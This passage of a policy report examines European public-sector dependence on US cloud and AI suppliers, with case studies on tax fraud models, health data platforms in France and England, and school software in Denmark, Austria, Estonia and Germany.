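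It is much harder to decide whether a national tax authority's fraud model needs a sovereign system. The model compares returns, bank data and company records, and gives each taxpayer a score that helps inspectors choose whom to audit. If it stopped for two weeks, inspectors could work from older lists. But a foreign government that read the scores would learn which companies were under suspicion, and one that obtained the model could tell its own companies how to avoid an audit. The authority may also have to audit the company that runs its computers, such as Amazon or Microsoft.

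This task would probably be on the public-order list, but one country might choose level 2 and another level 4. Level 2 seems too low because the cloud could still belong to a company that the authority audits. Level 4 may be impossible for a model that runs on Nvidia chips. The best fit is level 3 or the authority's own data centre, to which the levels would not apply.

Even the strictest assurance level would not make the model fair. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and its risk model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Dutch officials controlled that system, and foreign suppliers had little to do with the injustice. Taxpayers need a way to challenge a decision, and inspectors need to understand why the model picked someone, but an assurance level does not guarantee either.

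### What US sovereign clouds can promise

US companies have responded to European concerns with several kinds of "sovereign" cloud. Amazon opened one in Brandenburg in January 2026. It has its own German companies, EU-based staff and systems separate from Amazon's other clouds. Other offers rely on European partners. S3NS runs Google's software, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys.

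| Arrangement | Orders for stored files | Orders for text a model is processing | Orders to stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company's ordinary data centre in the EU | Little protection | Little protection | Little protection |
| Keys that only the customer holds | Strong protection | Little protection | None |
| Separate European subsidiary of a US company | Some protection | Some protection | May keep running for a while |
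| European-owned company running US software | Strong protection, if the software has no hidden access | Strong protection, on the same condition | Keeps running, but updates may stop |

Encryption protects data from a US order only if the provider has no usable copy of the key. In the strictest arrangement, the provider stores encrypted files, and its system must request access from the customer's key server each time it needs to unlock one. The customer can refuse, and a US order for the stored files would produce nothing readable. Many cheaper services let the customer supply a key but keep it on the provider's machines, where the provider could use it to obey an order.

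Even the strict arrangement leaves text exposed while a model processes it. Some newer chips reduce this exposure by encrypting the data in memory, which keeps the cloud company's engineers from reading it. The customer must then trust the chip's designer, usually Intel, AMD or Nvidia, all US companies. If the service is shut off, a key is also useless to a customer who has no copy of the files elsewhere.

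A US company's European subsidiary protects customers against many everyday problems. Engineers in Seattle cannot casually look at a customer's data, and a fault in a Virginia data centre need not affect one in Brandenburg. Local managers could also refuse an instruction that broke EU law. But the US parent owns the subsidiary and can replace those managers. The CLOUD Act covers data within a US company's control, and a US judge might decide that owning the subsidiary gives the parent control of its data.

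The Commission is inconsistent about providers' sovereign versions of their services. In the proposal's recitals, it argues that these do not solve the problems of foreign law and disruption, but in its impact assessment it expects partnerships with US companies to reach level 2. It also accepts there that other foreign-owned services could reach that level if they prove that they are free from foreign interference. A wholly US-owned provider would have to show that it "prevented" access by the US government, which Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate under oath he could not guarantee. A strict auditor would therefore reject such providers, though a lenient one might accept a promise to fight orders in court.

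European-owned partnerships have a stronger case. A US order to Google does not bind Thales, and S3NS could keep running the software it already has, but without security updates the service would become riskier every month. S3NS might qualify for level 3, which allows US software if auditors can check the important parts of the code and the provider has a plan for replacing it. But companies under US control could not provide technical support, and auditors would have to decide whether so much reliance on Google's software amounts to control by Google.

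### Too weak, or discriminatory?

The Open Markets Institute, a US anti-monopoly group, considers the proposal too weak, and the Commission's estimates partly support this view. In its impact assessment, the Commission assumes that 70% of public-sector uses would need level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. It also expects that the US hyperscalers will generally qualify for level 1, and their partnerships for level 2. Up to 90% of uses could therefore stay with US companies or US software. Yet the Commission wants European providers to double their share of the European market, from 15% to 30%, by 2035.

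The split is uncertain because it comes from discussions with three public authorities, which represented about 200 of an estimated 6,400 public bodies. It also counts uses without weighting them by spending or importance, so the 10% at levels 3 and 4 could include the police, the courts and the tax system.

A large share at level 1 is not necessarily a problem, since the parking assistant does not need more. Level 2 is a more serious weakness because it would cover tasks that governments consider important for public order but let auditors decide whether a US owner is acceptable. Negotiators could fix this by specifying which legal systems a provider must be immune from and what counts as proof.

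Foreign providers, by contrast, have repeatedly told the Commission that they want an open market, including for public contracts, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The Commission relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement that allows countries to restrict access when necessary to protect public order. Restrictions are easier to defend on that ground for a police database than for a parking permit system, which is another reason to keep the higher levels for a small number of tasks.

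Level 3 is open to some foreign providers. The Commission could approve a country whose data protection it considers adequate and whose government cannot force a provider to hand over data unlawfully, disrupt a service or withhold advanced technology. The United States would almost certainly fail these conditions under its current law. A strict reading could also exclude Japan and the United Kingdom, because both have export control laws.

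Most of these conditions exclude suppliers that an outside power could order to stop service, rather than all foreign suppliers. But the supplier's home country must also open its own cloud market and public contracts to EU companies, which has nothing to do with whether the supplier is safe. A trustworthy Canadian cloud provider could lose access because Canada favoured Canadian companies, so the charge of protectionism is partly fair.

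The rules on subsidiaries also apply to European companies. From level 2 up, an EU provider must separate itself legally and technically from any subsidiary abroad. This requirement addresses Barczentewicz's example of the Canadian order to OVHcloud, although a foreign court may not accept the separation.

### What it would cost to move

Sovereign clouds typically cost 10–30% more than ordinary ones, according to a Commission analysis cited in Brandsit's *The European cloud after the summer holidays*. The premium applies to US offers too. In January 2026, six services cost about 15% more on average in Amazon's sovereign cloud than in its ordinary Frankfurt data centres.

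Moving an application also has a cost, which the Commission estimates at €20,000–50,000 for a small one, €200,000 for a medium one and €500,000 for a large one. It expects the law to bring forward moves costing €3–15 billion across 6,400 public bodies, over three years from 2030.

One of its examples is a mid-sized municipality with 200 IT systems, 60 of them in the cloud. Moving all 60 would cost €4.7–6.0 million over five years. But 42 would need only level 1, for which the US hyperscalers should generally qualify, so most of those could stay with their present supplier. Moving only the other 18 would cost about €1.4–1.8 million, if their average cost were the same.

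For heavily used systems, the yearly premium matters more than the one-time cost of moving. The Commission describes an application that costs about €2 million a year to run and would take roughly one person-year to move. A premium of 10–30% would add €200,000–600,000 a year.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version of this assessment and called its benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". It rejected the second version because the Commission had left out transition costs and seemed to have overestimated the benefits. The Board approved a third version in May 2026 but still wanted the transition costs included in the main totals.

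The Commission replies that the law would not oblige anyone to move an existing service, and that many services would move anyway when their contracts end. This seems to conflict with the proposal, which gives public bodies at most 12 months to move when a risk assessment requires it. Letting them wait until the contract ends, except for the most dangerous dependencies, would make the change much cheaper.

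### Schleswig-Holstein's office software

The best-known test of the cost objection is in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which decided in April 2024 to replace Microsoft's products on about 30,000 government computers. LibreOffice replaced Word and Excel, and email moved to the open-source programs Thunderbird and Open-Xchange. By October 2025 the state had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, and by December almost 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice.

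Dirk Schrödter, the state's digital minister, expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on the move and on improving the software. At that rate, the savings would cover the spending in about seven months.

The figures exclude lost working time, which could easily change the result. Assuming the 30,000 employees each work 200 days a year and their time costs €50 an hour, a saving of €15 million equals three minutes of work per person per day. If staff needed four extra minutes a day to repair tables or look for messages, the lost time would cost the state more than it saved. Any such loss should shrink as staff get used to the programs, whereas the licence fees would have continued.

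Serious early problems included email outages and delays that disrupted work in 2025, including in the courts, and Schrödter apologised to staff. Kianusch Stender of the opposition Social Democrats said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new software. He had a political interest in saying so, just as Schrödter had an interest in the savings, and neither published a measurement of working time.

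Schleswig-Holstein's experience therefore weakens the claim that leaving US suppliers always costs more, but it is little help in estimating the price of a sovereign AI service. The state replaced expensive licences with software that anyone may copy for free. A tax authority that moves its fraud model to a European cloud still has to rent chips, probably at a higher price.

The remaining 20% of workplaces cannot easily leave Microsoft because their specialist applications depend on Word or Excel. Often, a developer years ago used those programs to produce letters or tables. Until the state replaces or rewrites those applications, it has to keep paying Microsoft for the people who use them.

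## Health data and medical AI

Hospitals face many of the same choices as tax offices, but their records stay sensitive for longer and much of their work is urgent. A health system can buy storage for its records, tools that analyse them, or a model that advises clinicians, and the risks of depending on a supplier differ for each. France's dispute over its Health Data Hub has been mainly about storage, while England's dispute over software from the US company Palantir is about analysis tools.

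### Why health records are a harder case

People cannot change a leaked diagnosis the way they can change a leaked password. A leaked record of HIV or of a psychiatric admission can harm someone decades later, and a genetic test also reveals something about relatives who never agreed to it.

Removing names gives limited protection. Researchers usually work with pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces the name so that they can follow the same patient over the years. Suppose an outsider knows a Frenchwoman's month and year of birth, the département she lives in (one of about 100 districts) and the day she entered hospital. France has about 67 million people, born in roughly 1,080 months, so on average about 310 people share her sex, birth month and département (67 million ÷ (2 × 1,080 × 100)). If one in six of them goes into hospital in a given year, about 52 remain, spread over 365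 days. The chance that anyone else was admitted on the same day as her is small, so the outsider can probably find her record and read the rest of it. Making the dates less precise would protect her better, but it would also hide a side effect that appears three weeks after an injection.

Medical research needs very large datasets. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a hospital that has given it to 2,000 people will probably see no cases, while a national database covering a million people who took it should contain about 100. Training a model on millions of scans takes more computing power than most hospitals own. A doctor in an emergency department needs to know about a patient's allergies within seconds, so even a secure system can be dangerous if it is often unavailable.

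### Why France chose Microsoft

France created the Health Data Hub in July 2019 to give researchers easier access to health data. Its most important source is the SNDS, a national database of health insurance claims and hospital stays that covers almost the whole population. The SNDS contains little clinical detail such as patients' weight or whether they smoke.

The health ministry was in a hurry because the government had made health a priority of its AI strategy in 2018. Officials compared cloud providers and concluded that no French company could match the US ones. In October 2019 they bought Microsoft Azure through UGAP, a public purchasing body, because it already had a framework contract and a dedicated tender would have taken months. They regarded Azure as a temporary host for a prototype. A November 2019 study, which the Health Data Hub (2024) later published, included a commitment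 that its algorithms would use standard technologies that did not depend on the host.

Officials gave little attention to CASD, a French secure computing centre that had served researchers since 2010. CASD would have needed more capacity and graphics chips, but it could perhaps have hosted the data until French clouds improved.

### What the regulator and the courts decided

In 2020, 18 plaintiffs, including doctors' unions, patient associations and open-source campaigners, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the hub. They objected mainly to the lack of a tender and to the reach of US law, according to InterHop (2020), a group that campaigns for open-source health software. The court refused in October. IAPP reported that the court accepted that US intelligence services might request the data, but did not think this justified a suspension. It also saw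 no satisfactory alternative for the research already under way, and asked the data protection authority, CNIL, to check that each use of the platform was necessary.

CNIL went further, saying in 2020 that only companies subject exclusively to EU jurisdiction should host and manage the data, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. It also worried that a second copy of a database on the whole population would give attackers another target, an objection that applies to a French host as well. The health insurance fund, Cnam, holds the original, and its board refused to hand over a copy while the hub used Azure, according to a 2021 hearing of the Assemblée nationale. The hub then temporarily withdrew its request to CNIL for permission to host a copy.

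Courts continued to allow Azure as a temporary solution. In June 2025, almost six years into the arrangement, the Conseil d'État (2025) rejected a suit by the French cloud company Clever Cloud and others. It found that the health minister had only proposed an interim arrangement and had not given up on an alternative.

The Conseil d'État gave the fullest reasoning on 20 March 2026, in *Association Les Licornes célestes et autres* (2026). CNIL had allowed the European Medicines Agency to use SNDS data on Azure for three years to study how common various diseases are in France. The court upheld the permission. The data would stay in French data centres, and only technical records of users' connections might reach Microsoft staff in the United States. The court could not completely rule out US authorities demanding health data through Microsoft's parent company, but it found the safeguards sufficient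 for a time-limited project. It cited pseudonymisation, limits on how long the hub keeps raw data, and checks on everything that leaves the platform.

The plaintiffs had also relied on article 31 of a 2024 law on securing the digital space. It covers state bodies that put especially sensitive data in a private cloud, if a breach could threaten public order, health or life, among other things. They must protect the data from access by foreign authorities that EU or national law does not authorise. The article explicitly covers the hub, but it left the details to a decree that the government was supposed to issue within six months. No decree existed when CNIL made its decision, so the court held that nobody could use article 31 to challenge that decision. The lack of a decree delayed much of the article's effect. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) notes that in February 2026 the decree was more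 than a year late.

### What the delay cost research

The hub had no copy of the SNDS, so its staff had to send code to Cnam, which extracted the data project by project. Researchers waited 18 months on average between submitting a project and receiving data, according to a 2023 official estimate. Finland took six to eleven months, and Germany was planning for three. Requests from private organisations fell from about 100 a year in 2018–2020 to 54 in 2022, then recovered.

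The hub lent staff to Cnam to speed up the work and says its average wait fell to four months in 2024, not counting CNIL's review. The hub's interim director, Laurent Vilbœuf, still called the delays excessive in March 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 6* (2026).

The choice of Microsoft caused only part of this, since an ethics committee and CNIL would have had to review most projects whoever hosted the data. But the missing copy of the main SNDS database affected nearly everyone on the platform, because 90% of the projects there used that database, according to the Health Data Hub's *Bilan 2024 et Programme de travail 2025* (2025).

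Azure cost the hub about €10.5 million from 2019 to February 2026, and consultants, mainly from Capgemini, cost about €10 million more. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, put the return at €500,000, against an expected €54 million. The hub disputes the figure, and Vilbœuf pointed out that it is hard to prove that a study avoided a treatment or saved a life.

In return, France had a working platform within months. By March 2026 the hub was supporting about 250 projects, and around 30 had finished. But the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 4* (2026) records the auditors telling deputies that a sovereign platform with fewer features would probably have had a smoother start and wider use. Nobody can test that, and projects that needed many graphics chips might have suffered. But the main obstacle was that Cnam and CNIL did not trust the host with a full copy, which better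 technology could not fix.

### The move to Scaleway

The hub asked cloud providers for offers in February 2026, and eight responded. On 23 April Plateforme des données de santé (2026), as the hub is officially called, announced that it had chosen the French company Scaleway. The hub had set more than 350 technical requirements. Six days later its new director, Hela Ghariani, told deputies that no bidder met all of them, but she thought her team and Scaleway could work around the gaps.

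Ghariani said that French clouds had improved a good deal since a comparison in 2023, especially in controlling users' access, managing encryption keys and offering Kubernetes. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, suspected that French and US providers had not been asked the same questions in that comparison. Vilbœuf could not say whether the comparison had been objective.

The hub expected to run its own copy of the SNDS between late 2026 and early 2027, after a security audit and CNIL's approval. It planned to keep Azure running alongside Scaleway for 12 to 18 months because more than 250 projects still used Azure, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026). Choosing Scaleway therefore did not immediately end the hub's dependence on Microsoft. Ghariani expected the running costs to be similar, so the main extra expense would be paying for two platforms at once.

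Scaleway was still working towards SecNumCloud, the French certificate that protects against foreign law, when the hub chose it, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*. Scaleway already held the HDS certificate, which France requires of companies that host health data. HDS covers security but not sovereignty, and 302 providers have it, compared with about nine for SecNumCloud.

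Oddly, the hub's pseudonymised research data is subject to stricter sovereignty rules than the data held by Doctolib, a private company that books appointments and stores medical information under patients' names. Doctolib needs only HDS certification. A decree of March 2026 tightened the rules for HDS hosts, but AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group, explains that health data can still be transferred abroad if the transfer meets the conditions of EU data protection law. In November 2026 the Cour des comptes also criticised hospitals' own research databases. According to *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026), these had received €75 million of public money but were not always required to use the most sovereign hosting.

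The auditors want HDS to include SecNumCloud's protection against non-European law. Ghariani favours a gradual approach because so few providers would currently qualify. The requirement could sensibly apply first to large collections of identifiable records and later to small clinics.

### England's Federated Data Platform

In November 2023, England's health service, the NHS, awarded a group of companies led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years for the Federated Data Platform. The platform brings together data that a hospital already holds in separate systems. A manager can see the waiting list, operating theatre schedule and staff rota on one screen, and offer a cancelled slot to a patient who is ready for surgery.

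Palantir's work for the NHS began in March 2020 with a pandemic contract for £1, followed by one for £23 million that December. The NHS, unlike France in 2019, held a competition for its Federated Data Platform, but by then its staff had been using Palantir's software for three years.

The safeguards mainly limit what Palantir may do with the data. Each hospital has its own section of the platform and decides who can see its records. Palantir may process data only on NHS instructions and may not use it to train its own models. Another US company, IQVIA, supplies software that removes or masks identifying details when data moves between parts of the platform. These safeguards do not make it easy to leave, because a hospital could take its data elsewhere but would have to rebuild the screens, alerts and routines that its staff had developed in Palantir's software.

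By the end of 2024, fewer than a quarter of England's 215 hospital trusts were actively using the platform, although the number has grown since. The NHS hired the consultancy KPMG to promote it. Leeds Teaching Hospitals, which already had good tools, said it would lose functions by switching. The NHS credits the platform with tens of thousands of extra operations, but hospitals were not randomly assigned to use it, so those that joined early may have been improving anyway.

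Many objections concern Palantir itself, which also works for US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. In 2025, the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, voted against Palantir's role. Critics also complain that patients cannot opt out and that the NHS published the contract with most pages blacked out.

These objections to Palantir have practical consequences, however good its software is. In the summer of 2021, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their data for research and planning because of a plan, unrelated to Palantir, to collect family doctors' records. If an unpopular supplier has a similar effect, researchers will lose data, and the people who remain may no longer represent the population.

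### What the European Health Data Space allows

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research will apply from March 2029. Each country will need a health data access body, which grants permits to use records for research, statistics and policy. Companies and universities can apply, and the permitted purposes include training and testing AI for healthcare. The regulation forbids using the data to advertise, refuse someone a job or raise their insurance premium. Patients can opt out, with some exceptions.

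Permits depend on the purpose rather than on who owns the applicant, so a US developer's European subsidiary can apply. Its staff must train the model inside a secure computing environment and may take out only material that contains no personal data. This is difficult to check for a large model, which may have memorised parts of some records, so the access body has to test whether the model can reproduce a patient's details before the developer can take it out. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, but the regulation does not clearly oblige them to release the model itself, so a company could sell it to the hospitals that supplied the records.

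Access bodies must store and process personal data in the EU, or in a country whose data protection the Commission considers adequate. That exception may cover US companies that have joined the current transfer agreement, but a US-owned cloud in Frankfurt meets the location rule without it. Member states may choose to require that records used in treating patients be stored in the EU.

France wanted a rule like its own article 31, but Ghariani told deputies that it won only the location requirement. She expects the French access body to refuse to share data with countries that have weaker hosting standards, and others to challenge those refusals in court. The Commission plans to issue the detailed security rules by mid-2027.

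Countries could avoid part of this conflict if each ran the same code on its own records and shared only the totals. French records, for example, would never leave France. This works well for counting side effects. Training a large model this way is harder, because the countries have to exchange updates to its parameters repeatedly, and those updates can also reveal information about patients.

### Buying storage

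Patients benefit from secure, reliable data storage, and large commercial clouds often provide this better than a hospital's own servers. Publicly run servers are not automatically safer. In May 2021, a ransomware attack forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide.

The argument for public control is also strong, because a national database is valuable to foreign governments and AI developers, and switching suppliers later cannot undo a leak. Several European companies can now store such data, so a health system gives up little by choosing one. Commercial storage is acceptable for identifiable records and national databases if no foreign authority can compel the provider to hand them over and the hospital regularly tests a second copy that staff can read during an outage. A US cloud could still hold encrypted backups, as long as only the hospital has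 the key.

### Buying analysis tools

A hospital that rejects a better analysis tool on principle can delay its patients' treatment. If it adopts the tool, its staff come to depend on it more each year as they build their daily routines around it.

A commercial supplier, even a US one, is acceptable for planning operations if the hospital can leave at a known cost. The contract should state the price of leaving and require the supplier to export the data and the rules behind each report in formats that other software can read. It should also bar the supplier from using the data for its own purposes, and allow a hospital with better tools to keep them, as Leeds wanted to. Independent researchers should compare hospitals that use the tool with similar ones that do not, because otherwise patients and ministers cannot tell whether it is worth £330 million.

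These conditions do not stop US authorities from ordering a US supplier to hand over readable records stored on its machines. For psychiatric notes or genetic data, the hospital should run the software on servers that the supplier cannot reach without permission.

### Buying a model that advises clinicians

The argument for using the best available tool, wherever it comes from, is strongest in medicine. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The software came from ScreenPoint Medical, a Dutch company, so the best tool is not always American.

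Suppose a US model finds 640 cancers a year among 100,000 women, a European model finds 600, and radiologists without AI find 500 (the European figure is invented). Choosing the European model would mean finding 40 fewer cancers a year. If the US model became unavailable, radiologists would find about 12 fewer cancers for each month without it. The European model would be better for patients only if the US model were unavailable for more than three months every year.

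That calculation assumes that radiologists who lose access to AI work as well as they did before they had it, which may not be true. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22% after they had become used to it. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the drop. If the radiologists in the example found only 450 cancers without AI, the break-even point would fall to about two and a half months, which still favours the US model.

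A hospital has to know which model is best for its own patients. Epic, a US maker of hospital software, sold a model meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on the university's patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases and performed far worse than Epic had reported. A national health service could keep a secret set of recent cases and test every model on it, including new versions of those it already uses.

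A commercial model is therefore acceptable if regulators have approved it as a medical device, it passes such a test, and the supplier cannot change it without notice. Clinicians should also regularly work without it. Where possible, the hospital should run a fixed version on its own servers, which is realistic for specialised models that analyse scans. Developers of the most capable general models usually offer them only through a cloud, so a hospital that wants to use one to summarise patients' histories has to choose between a better summary and control over the records.

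## Schools and regulators

Schools hold sensitive records, as hospitals do, but the users of school software are children, who cannot refuse it and may use it for more than ten years. Regulators face a different problem, because they may have to investigate the company that runs their own email.

### What is at stake in a classroom

A school account can record a child's homework, messages and searches from the first year onwards. Parents have little say in this because a child without an account cannot take part in the lesson.

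Children also get used to the tools, so a company that gives schools cheap software can hope that pupils will later ask for it at work. With AI, the habit often starts outside school. In The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, a woman who oversees technology at an Estonian school says most students want to keep using the programs they already have. A school that avoids ChatGPT will therefore not prevent the habit, though giving everyone an account spreads it to those who weren't already using it.

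Chatbots give their developers a newer kind of influence over schools, because they can shape what children learn. Unlike a word processor, a chatbot can explain the causes of the First World War, and its developer decides which questions it refuses and how it treats disputed ones. A teacher can read a textbook before the school buys it, and the text stays the same all year, whereas a developer can change a chatbot's model overnight.

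### The Chromebooks of Helsingør

In 2019 a father in the Danish town of Helsingør found his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids' data on school laptops* (2024). The computer was a Chromebook, a cheap laptop that runs Google's software.

Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, first criticised the town in 2021. On 14 July 2022 it banned the town from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Google's school software. EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022) lists infringements of the rules on risk assessment and on sending data outside the EU. Datatilsynet confirmed the ban in August and suspended it three weeks later, after the town had identified unlawful uses and unaddressed risks. Datatilsynet's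 *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* records that the town received four orders in place of the ban, as did 52 other municipalities.

Datatilsynet's (2024) main finding, in January 2024, was that the municipalities had no legal basis for passing pupils' data to Google for some of the purposes Google then pursued. They could share data to provide teaching services, keep those services secure and meet legal duties, but not to help Google improve its products, according to Digital Watch's *Danish DPA restricts schools from sending student data to Google*.

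In June 2024 Google promised KL, the association of Danish municipalities, that it would stop collecting and using pupils' data, presumably for its own purposes, since Google has to process an essay to store it. DKNyt's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* reports that Datatilsynet accepted the solution but still wanted clearer contracts, and wanted municipalities to keep track of the data when Google changed the terms. In January 2026 Datatilsynet issued "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities for having bought the product without the necessary checks. Lov&Data's *Nytt om personvern* (2026) reports that the decision was based on the principle that a public body cannot lawfully buy and use a product if it cannot establish what the product does with personal data.

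The municipalities won a real concession by negotiating together, and they kept their Chromebooks. But the boy was about 13 by the time Google agreed. The ban had lasted eight weeks, several of them in the summer holidays. A ban is hard to maintain once lessons depend on a product, because it harms pupils before it harms the supplier.

### Austria and Microsoft 365 Education

In June 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed two complaints about Microsoft's software for schools. In one, a pupil's father had asked what data Microsoft held on his child. The school, the education ministry and Microsoft referred him to one another, and none of them could explain what Microsoft collected, according to CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students*.

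In October 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that Microsoft had violated a pupil's right of access to their data. Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR* reports that the authority also objected to tracking cookies and ordered that the data concerned be deleted. Microsoft had given the ministry too little information for schools to meet their own legal duties. The authority decided a second complaint on 21 January 2026 and gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using technically unnecessary cookies. A Microsoft spokesperson told AFP that the company was reviewing the decision and that Microsoft 365 Education met the required standards.

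Microsoft also argued that its Irish subsidiary was responsible for the product in Europe. The authority rejected this, according to CADE's *Austrian watchdog orders Microsoft to stop tracking schoolchildren in Microsoft 365 Education*. Most of the public detail comes from noyb, which brought the case. Each complaint concerned an individual pupil, and the decisions did not ban Microsoft 365 from Austrian schools.

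In both countries, the public buyer did not know what it had bought, and switching to a European supplier would not by itself have fixed that. The Austrian school and ministry said they did not know about the cookies, but a technician with an ordinary browser can list a website's cookies in minutes. A ministry that employed a few such technicians could check each product before buying it and again after every large update.

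### Estonia's AI Leap and Germany's telli

Estonia brought US products into its schools through a national programme, AI Leap, which the president's digital council, the education ministry and technology entrepreneurs set up in 2025. Germany's 16 states, which run its schools, commissioned their own chatbot, telli, from FWU, a media institute they jointly own. FWU renamed it AIS.chat in May 2026 because its permission to use the old name was running out (FWU, *Neuer Name für den KI-Chatbot*, 2026).

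The Estonian figures below come mainly from GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, and the budget comes from *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout*. Most of the German details come from heise online's *Telli* and the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Was genau hat der Senat mit KI-Systemen in unseren Schulen vor?* (2026), in which Berlin's government answers questions from a Green member of the city's parliament.

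| | Estonia: AI Leap | Germany: telli, now AIS.chat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers taking part in March 2026 | Available to public schools in at least 12 Länder; number of users not published at launch |
| Cost | €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026; half the programme's money is private | Public money for school technology; no separate figure for the chatbot |
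| Models | ChatGPT Edu for students; ChatGPT and Gemini for teachers | Each Land chooses; Lower Saxony offers three OpenAI models, two from Meta and one from Mistral |
| Safeguards | A chatbot that guides students instead of giving answers; teacher training | Pseudonyms for teachers, anonymous codes for pupils, deletion of chats |
| Evaluation | Randomised trial of the effect on learning | In Berlin, a planned review of data protection and the models, but not of learning |

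The programmes' costs are hard to compare. Estonia's €3.2 million comes to about €140 for each of the 23,000 students and teachers in the original plan, but the figure predates the launch and may or may not include the private half. In Germany the chatbot is part of a much larger project to build an adaptive learning system, for which FWU awarded a contract in November 2025. In *Beitrag der Bundesregierung am Einsatz von KI-Lernplattform in Bundesländern*, Sitte, Gohlke and colleagues cite 2023 press reports of a €55 million federal contribution to that project.

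Not everyone with an account uses it. About half of the 20,000 Estonian students were using the new platform in May 2026, according to Fintech Baltic. Uptake was faster among teachers. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the share with activated accounts rose from 59% in December 2025 to 71% in March 2026, and that weekly users rose from 1,456 to 3,523. These figures do not quite fit GovInsider's total of 4,900 teachers, since 71% of that is about 3,480, fewer than the number of weekly users. The growth is probably real, but the sources seem to count teachers differently.

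### How public is the public chatbot?

The German states own telli's code and control its operation, but most of the models it uses are American. In Lower Saxony, five of the six models come from OpenAI and Meta. The sixth, Mistral Nemo, is a small model from 2024 that Mistral developed with Nvidia.

FWU says that all the models run on servers in the EU and that nobody uses the chats for training, and concludes that the service differs fundamentally from commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. That is fair for the accounts and the data rules, but a pupil who selects GPT-5 gets an answer from a model that OpenAI developed for ChatGPT. Berlin's government told the Green deputy that the law would not rule out US models. It added that the models were self-hosted or ran at "MS Irland", presumably Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. US law can therefore reach part of the service. The government of North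 Rhine-Westphalia had stated in July 2025 that every connected model ran in a German data centre, according to Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Wann folgt Nordrhein-Westfalen dem Bremer Beispiel* (2025). Either the hosting differs between Länder or it changed between the two governments' statements.

Telli's design limits what such an order could reveal. Teachers log in under a pseudonym, and their chats are deleted after 30 days. Pupils enter with a code that several of them can share, and their chats exist only in the browser and disappear when they close the tab. However, a pupil who asks for help with an essay about her parents' divorce may type in their names. Berlin relies on teachers to warn pupils against this. Its government says only that a later review might consider an automatic filter for personal data.

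The deputy also asked what would happen if a supplier disappeared or raised its prices. The government replied that another contractor could run telli, since the Länder have the code, and that it works in any cloud. This protects the part of telli that teachers see, including the assistants they have set up for their lessons, but not access to GPT-5, which the Länder can only rent. They can keep their copies of Meta's Llama 3.3, but the licence for its successor, Llama 4, excludes them.

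Universities in North Rhine-Westphalia have a service with fewer such limits. Since April 2026 the state has paid for shared access to open-weight models, including Mistral Small 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to TU Dortmund's *„Inferenz NRW“ ist gestartet*. FWU could cheaply test whether schools need other models by offering only open-weight ones in some schools for a term and comparing lessons there with those in other schools.

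German schools are still free to choose something else. Thuringia chose telli because the Länder could share it without licences, but its schools may buy their own tools. According to a deputy's question in Thüringer Landtag's *Einsatz von KI-Tools an Thüringer Bildungseinrichtungen* (2025), four other Länder had adopted fobizz, a commercial German product. n-tv's *Sachsen-Anhalt setzt KI-Chatbot an Schulen ein* (2026) reports that one of them, Saxony-Anhalt, gave its schools AIS.chat in August 2026. News4teachers' *Schluss mit Kabelsalat?* (2026) reports that in November six Länder were also buying a joint school platform, again for voluntary use, to depend less on Microsoft and Google.

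### Finding out whether pupils learn

Estonia is doing more than Germany to find out whether AI helps students. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a trial that assigns the app at random and compares students' test results, motivation and persistence. Since OpenAI has an interest in the result, the universities should publish their analysis plan in advance and keep the right to publish whatever they find.

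The trial also uses students' chat logs, which show whether a student worked through a problem or just asked for the answer. The same study would not be possible with Telli, because it deletes pupils' chats when they close the tab. A fair compromise would be for a university to store the logs of a small group of pupils whose parents agree.

Telli's advantage is that a Land can change the model without changing what pupils see. Estonia's app was built for ChatGPT Edu with OpenAI's help, so changing supplier would probably mean rebuilding part of it. Estonia also negotiated with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to AI Leap's *For whom and when*, and its teachers already use Gemini. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research plans to add another 38,000 students from September 2026, according to its *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. Building in the option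 of a second model would be easier now than after every vocational school has adopted the first.

### When a regulator relies on the company it supervises

A ministry that depends on a supplier gets a worse deal. If a regulator depends on one, everyone the regulator protects may lose. The argument is that such an authority will struggle to inspect or punish the company, for several reasons:

- An order to suspend the company's service would also stop the authority's own work.
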